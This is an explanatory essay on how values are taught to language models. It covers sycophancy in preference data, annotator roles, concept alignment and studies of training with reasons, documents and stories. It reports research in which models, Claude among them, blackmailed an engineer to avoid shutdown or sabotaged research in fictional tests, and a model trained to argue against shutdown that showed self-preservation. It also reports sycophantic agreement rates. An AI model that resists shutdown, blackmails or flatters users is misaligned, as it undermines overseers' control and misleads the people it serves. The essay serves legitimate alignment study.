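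The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses lowered it to 0.6%. A search of the full dataset found only eleven examples in which a user corrected a fact, and none showed sycophancy. Reading the examples would not have revealed the problem, and filtering out the most suspicious ones had little effect.

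Replacing human annotators with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from a judge with written criteria for values such as supportiveness. Some criteria rewarded validating the user's views. They picked twenty values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy and, for each, compared a model trained to show the value with one trained to show its opposite. The average gap in inappropriate agreement between the two grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps to 2.95 after 1,000, as one would expect if optimization amplifies a bias in the reward. Twenty randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

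### Are newer models less sycophantic?

*Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that models from around 2024, such as GPT-4o mini, agreed with users much less than ChatGPT-3.5 did, but avoided taking a position more often.

Later measurements show no steady decline. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48 for three successive generations of Google's Gemini models. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 102 models from 17 companies for advice on thirty decisions, such as how to invest, and mentioned which way the user was leaning. Every model, including those current in September 2026, gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend since 2024. The study measured one-sided advice, so it doesn't show whether models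 still endorse false beliefs.

In the same study, people who talked to a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic rated it slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary version. User feedback may therefore favor agreement only up to a point.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested fourteen models on claims that called for correction or caution. The models agreed inappropriately between 0.18% and 47.88% of the time, with some Claude models near the low end. Adding a one-paragraph user profile just before the question raised the rate for all fourteen models, by 0.3 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 percentage points for GPT-4o mini. The profiles and questions were synthetic, so these figures don't show how often the models agree inappropriately in everyday use.

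## Can values be specified through repeated human feedback?

Someone teaching a model the concept "fair" may not know the right label for every case in advance, as they would with "red." For a new case, such as two patients who need the same kidney, they may have to work out an answer on the spot, and they might give a different one a week later.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often people change their answer when asked the same moral question again. They asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When nearly everyone agreed on the patient, people almost never changed their answer. On controversial comparisons, they changed it 10 to 18% of the time. One controversial comparison was between a patient who had waited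 five years for a kidney and would gain 10 years of life, and a patient who had waited three years and would gain 20.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found similar rates, 6 to 20% on average, among 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Some seemed to weigh fewer factors over time, while others wavered without a clear pattern. Models trained on people's choices predicted the less stable participants' answers less accurately.

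People who changed their minds while labeling web pages ended up with a definition, but when someone's choices between patients change, it isn't clear which answer a model should learn. Suppose one person chooses patient A in three sessions, thinks it over, and chooses B in the next two. Another chooses A, B, A, B, A because they are tired. Both chose A 60% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives A the same lead of 0.4 points for both. But B is arguably the first person's considered view, and the second person may not have one.

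### Three views of what annotators supply

If nobody knows the right answer beforehand, it is unclear what an annotator's label stands for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three views:

- **Extension:** Annotators stand in for the system's designers, who would judge every case themselves if they had time.
- **Evidence:** Annotators tell the designers something they don't know, either about a fact or about what a community thinks.
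- **Authority:** Annotators have the right to decide, as representatives of the public.

The choice of view affects whom a company should hire and what it should do when they disagree. Suppose ten annotators judge whether a joke is offensive, and seven say yes:

| View | Whom to choose | How to check their labels | What the 7–3 split means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | people who judge as the designers would | compare them with the designers' own labels | some annotators misjudged what the designers want |
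| Evidence about a fact | people with relevant knowledge | see whether annotators agree | the answer is probably yes |
| Evidence about a community | a representative sample | agreement is no test | about 70% of the community would be offended |
| Authority | a random, representative sample | agreement is no test | "yes" wins, if majority rule is fair here |

Under the extension view, designers who find the joke harmless can overrule all ten annotators. Under the authority view, they can't.

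Majority voting makes most sense for facts. If eleven annotators are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 75% of the time. A shared bias would remove much of that benefit.

Companies have taken different views of annotators' role. OpenAI wrote that it was aligning InstructGPT to its own researchers' preferences, and it tested candidate annotators on how often they agreed with the researchers. Anthropic, in its early work on RLHF, let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't select them for agreement. The paper classes Anthropic's approach as an example of the evidence view. Its example of the authority view is jury learning, in which a developer decides which groups' judgments should count and in what proportion.

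If a company wants annotators to represent the public but drops those who disagree with its staff, it ends up with its staff's opinions. If its instructions are vague, some annotators will apply what they take to be company policy and others their own standards, so the feedback will mix the two.

The paper therefore recommends different procedures for different kinds of questions. Designers can decide a chatbot's tone themselves, people with medical knowledge can check a dosage, and a representative sample can show what a community finds offensive. Whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy should be decided by annotators who have the authority to do so. How to combine their votes remains an open question, and pooling their comparisons can favor a response other than the one most of them rank first.

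These views also suggest different ways to treat unstable answers. Designers who use annotators as an extension of themselves can give their own answer instead. If the labels are evidence, designers can reasonably average out random variation. If annotators have authority, a later considered decision arguably replaces an earlier one, as a new law replaces an old one.

### Why values depend on concepts

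Even a clear and legitimate judgment can teach the wrong value if the model doesn't share the concepts behind it. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values. An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), analyzes the problem for a learner that infers what people want from their actions. For example, if someone stands in a bike lane without knowing what it is, an observer who doesn't realize they lack the concept might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

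In another of their examples, Alice wants coffee and would rather go to a bakery than a fast-food restaurant. The only way to the bakery is through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked, so she gets fast food. An observer who assumes she knows will infer that she prefers fast food.

A more careful observer considers both what Alice prefers and what she knows, which gives four combinations. If all four are equally likely at first, her choice rules out only "prefers the bakery and knows about the building". The probability that she prefers the bakery falls from 50% to 33% instead of zero. If the observer later sees her choose a bakery that opens onto the street, only the true combination remains, which is that she prefers the bakery and didn't know about the building.

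Rane and colleagues simulated this with three mazes. The simulated person didn't notice the passages through some obstacles and could reach the preferred goal in only one maze. A learner that inferred only rewards confidently got the preference wrong, because it had seen the person visit the other goal twice and the preferred goal once. A learner that also inferred what the person had noticed got it right. When 100 people watched the same routes, their conclusions were much closer to the second learner's.

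The researchers also give a limit on how much worse a learner can do by ignoring the person's picture of the world:

$$\text{performance gap} \le \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \cdot D$$

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, D is the greatest difference between what the person expects an action to do and what it does, and γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. The factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so a small misunderstanding can matter much more when the learner plans far ahead.

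Approval can mislead a model in the same way. Suppose a person approves when a chatbot refuses to reveal someone's medical record, and disapproves when it gives out an unlisted address. The person is judging by privacy, but a model whose nearest concept is "unpublished information" can fit both judgments. It would then compile a stranger's published photos, workplace and daily routine into a single file. If the person objects, the model can learn an exception for such files, but without a concept closer to privacy it will probably make a similar mistake elsewhere.

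### What people can be persuaded to call good

A model could also have the right concept available and still learn a different one from correct-looking labels. The blog post *Communicating concepts in value learning* raises the worry that labeled examples will end up specifying "stuff that humans can be convinced is good". The table compares that rule with the intended one:

| Answer | "good" | "people can be convinced it is good" | The person's label |
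|---|---|---|---|
| good and convincing | yes | yes | yes |
| bad and unconvincing | no | no | no |
| good but unconvincing | yes | no | no |
| bad but convincing | no | yes | yes |

The labels match the wrong rule in every row. A well-chosen case can usually rule out an unintended concept, as the blue square ruled out "red or square". Here, however, the person mislabels every case that separates the two rules, so labeling more of them reinforces the wrong one. Sycophancy is a familiar form of this problem, since agreeing with people is one way to convince them.

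A commenter on the post describes another gap in what examples can teach. Suppose a very capable AI system sees millions of acceptable and unacceptable burritos and then has to make a new one. It could add a new kind of poison. The examples include only things that people or nature could already make, so in the features they cover, the poisoned burrito would resemble the good ones more than the bad ones.

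The post also criticizes value learning for relying too much on labels and too little on unlabeled data. This criticism applies less to today's language models, which are trained on text about poisons and would probably flag one in a burrito. But general knowledge doesn't remove the problem in the table, because a model that can tell good answers from convincing ones still gets a higher reward for the convincing ones.

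### Can repeated correction catch the errors?

Arguably, people don't have to specify a value all at once. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a 2025 literature review, describes alignment as iterative and two-way, because values depend on context and contexts change. A person may be unable to define fairness but still notice when a model treats someone unfairly, and each objection eliminates some of the rules the model might have learned. Repeated feedback also lets people revise a value when they change their minds.

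This works only for errors that someone sees and recognizes. Suppose a model makes a certain kind of mistake in a share *p* of cases, a reviewer who sees the mistake recognizes it with probability *q*, and reviewers check *n* random cases. The probability that they catch it at least once is

$$1 - (1 - pq)^n$$

If a mistake occurs in 1% of cases and reviewers recognize it half the time, 500 checks have a 92% chance of catching it. If it occurs in one case in 10,000, the chance falls to 2.5%. Choosing cases where the mistake is more likely can make up for its rarity. But if reviewers never recognize the mistake, because the answer convinces all of them, no number of checks will help.

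Waiting to see the consequences before giving feedback can raise *q*. An investor may approve of bad financial advice on the day they get it but not after losing money. So later feedback can expose errors that immediate approval would reinforce, although the harm may already be done.

Anthropic's Claude models have made errors in cases that their corrections didn't cover. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, released in 2025, nearly all the training for harmless behavior used conversations in which the model had no tools. Researchers then tested models as agents in fictional dilemmas, and some, including Claude, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the blackmail mainly to this gap in the training. Their attempts to fix it show that the result depends heavily on what a correction contains.

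### From right conduct to reasons

The researchers used three tests in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. They first generated similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant did the right thing. Although these examples closely resembled the tests, the rate fell only to 15%. Selecting responses with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well, apparently because that model also assessed conduct in such situations unreliably.

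Next, the researchers generated new responses with an added instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training. The assistant still did the right thing in every training example, but it discussed its ethical reasons more often. With the best instruction, misconduct fell to about 3%.

In the most efficient training data, a user faced a dilemma and asked for advice, rather than the model facing one itself. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than staff can respond. The assistant declines to pick a number, explains why people with operational responsibility should make that decision, and suggests faster responses for measures that are easy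 to reverse.

| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, right conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment, ahead of models trained on either amount of near-test data. The broader assessment matters because training on near-copies of a test can improve the score without fixing the wider problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

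To make the advice data, Claude wrote and revised the users' questions, drafted answers, and then rewrote each answer with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution in view, the company's written account of how Claude should think and behave. Skipping the revision of the questions hardly changed the results, but skipping the rewriting of the answers raised misconduct from about 1% to 19%, close to the rate without any extra training.

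Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn why good conduct makes sense. That may well be right, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of giving reasons. The added instructions also asked for honesty, deference and caution, and the final rewriting could improve an answer in any way the constitution covers. Even in the paper's sample response without an added instruction, the assistant refuses to sabotage a rival partly because that would compromise its integrity. So the better data contained fuller reasons, and probably better answers too.

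### Tests that try to isolate the reasons

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the idea on a smaller scale. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on math solutions with the final answer in a box, then asked it other kinds of questions, such as what gift to buy. It boxed only 10.3% of these answers. When every training response also began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%.

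The training examples fit both "box math answers" and "box all answers". The added sentence states the broader rule and works much like feature feedback. But a sentence stating only that the question came from a larger set of problems raised the rate to 62.5%, and the researchers can't explain why. Other filler sentences had smaller effects. Some of the benefit of adding a reason may therefore not depend on the reason's content.

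A second experiment comes closer to testing a value. The researchers trained one model on advice that gave weight to animal suffering, and another on the same recommendations with ordinary practical reasons in place of the concern for animals. On 200 new prompts, the model trained with the ethical reasons showed more concern for animals. However, the judge scored expressions of concern, which the first model's training responses contained and the second's largely lacked. Comparing what the two models recommend in new situations would be a better test of the value.

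Reasons can also help bad values carry over to new situations. In a third experiment, the model learned to argue against being shut down. The training responses with the most explicit reasons for its continued existence produced the strongest self-preservation in new scenarios.

Training on examples can also generalize beyond the categories they cover when the reasons aren't varied in a controlled way. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and fine-tuned it on responses that followed a constitution. The model became significantly safer even in categories of harm left out of the fine-tuning data. So the modest fall from 22% to 15% at Anthropic doesn't mean that examples always teach only a narrow rule.

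### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to teach values before the model learned to hold conversations. They trained a base model on generated documents about Claude's constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AI characters who behave well. After ordinary chat training, the best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 65% is higher than the 22% above because it comes from a different starting model and covers only the blackmail test.

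The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of them to the documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers think stories help because a narrator can describe a character's reasons and state of mind as well as their actions, but they don't know which features matter. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

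The model seemed to have learned some of this as facts about Claude rather than as its own outlook. It gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and better examples of conversation didn't remove the difference.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a less encouraging result. Researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of documents in which AI systems choose well, and a second copy on documents in which they choose badly. They then trained both copies in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The good documents improved results on questions close to their content. In more realistic conversations, the two copies did about equally well on most tests, and in agentic tasks neither differed clearly from a model trained without such documents. However, the good documents did reduce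 blackmail.

The two companies' experiments differ in ways that could explain this. OpenAI's documents described AI systems choosing between two actions, while Anthropic's also discussed a particular character and its principles at length. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas Anthropic followed them with reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Documents may work best when later training gives the model chances to use what they describe.

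Training on documents first may also help a value persist through later training. De la Fuente and Conmy took two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model trained to avoid self-interested misconduct and trained both further on unrelated tasks. At its worst point, the version trained only on example responses lost 88% of the improvement, while the version first trained on documents lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run.

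### Stating an inferred preference in words

The model can also suggest reasons to the person. Wojtowicz and colleagues built a system that lets people edit its inferences about their choices. They had a language model list possible reasons for many pairs of options and condense them into ten properties, which for moral dilemmas include privacy, tradition and social harmony. After each choice, the person can correct the system's inferences about the three properties on which the two options differ most.

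The system then looks for weights θ on the ten properties that minimize

$$\text{error in predicting choices} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta - \bar{\theta}\|^2$$

where θ̄ stands for the weights that the person's corrections imply. The number λ discourages extreme weights, and μ sets how much the corrections count. If someone chooses to keep a friend's secret but rejects the inference that they value privacy, the last term pulls the weight on privacy down, and the model has to explain the choice in some other way.

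Each person made twenty choices. Using the ten named properties instead of ten random directions in the model's representation raised accuracy on held-out choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Corrections changed accuracy further, by these amounts:

| How people corrected the inferences | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove each one | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Choose one of five levels | +2.3 | +2.6 |

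Corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. The negative result for films is too small to be meaningful, but people in that group still clearly preferred the summary based on their corrections. A description can therefore feel right without predicting choices any better, which is a reason for caution if a company treats people's approval as proof of accuracy.

Predictive accuracy isn't a perfect measure for values either. Someone who reads that they consistently put tradition before honesty may decide they were wrong to do so. Their correction would make the model worse at predicting their habits but better at representing their values. The experiment can't distinguish such a correction from a mistaken one. The wording of the question about dilemmas, "more ethical or understandable", was also ambiguous, because people can understand an action they consider wrong.

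### Examples, reasons and written principles

Suppose a company wants its support chatbot to treat customers fairly. An annotator approves a late refund for someone who was in hospital when the deadline passed. That example fits "refund anyone who asks late", "refund sick customers" and many other rules. If the annotator adds that the customer couldn't have asked sooner, the chatbot can apply the same reason to someone whose internet was down. A written principle such as "treat customers fairly" covers every case, including customers who forgot the deadline, but it doesn't specify whether those customers should get a refund.

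Examples show what people want more clearly in the cases they cover than in other cases. To teach a value through preference pairs, the two responses in a pair also have to differ in that value, and in *Value Drifts* most ordinary preference pairs did not. Giving reasons helps a model generalize, but a person can give a reason that sounds good and wasn't their actual reason.

The difficulty with written principles is interpretation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) measures it by asking a set of reasonable interpreters whether an action complies with the rules. If P(y) is the share who give verdict y, their disagreement is

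$$D = -\sum_y P(y) \log_2 P(y)$$

D is 1 bit if ten interpreters split evenly between "complies" and "violates", 0.47 bits if nine agree, and zero if all ten do. One remedy the paper takes from law is to limit the acceptable methods of interpretation, as courts do with their canons for reading statutes.

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model takes the place of human annotators and judges responses by interpreting written principles. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* points out that the designers extend their own judgment when they write the principles, but the model applies them using what it learned about words such as "harmful" from its training text. In a later variant, a representative group of people chooses the principles, which gives the public a say in the wording, but the model still uses its own concepts to decide hard cases.

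The wording of a value is also a poor guide to what else a model will learn with it. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained four models on 49 of them, one value at a time. They then measured how each model's support for the other values changed. A model that went from siding with a second value in 40% of conflicts to 70% would score 0.5, because it closed half the gap to 100%.

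Similarity between the values' written descriptions hardly predicted these scores (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the models' internal activity when acting on the values predicted them much better (0.45), though well short of the 0.89 that a perfect measure could reach. A small text-matching model compared the descriptions, and a person reading them might do better. But the same kind of text matching worked substantially better on example responses than on descriptions, so the examples contained information about the values that the descriptions lacked.

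This is a practical reason to combine the methods, and Kutasov and colleagues also report that teaching principles together with examples seemed to work best. The measure of disagreement could help choose the examples. If ten interpreters agree that the customer in hospital should get a refund but split evenly over the customer who forgot, the second case is the one to ask people about. Their answer would settle a question the principle leaves open, provided the company has decided whose answer should count.
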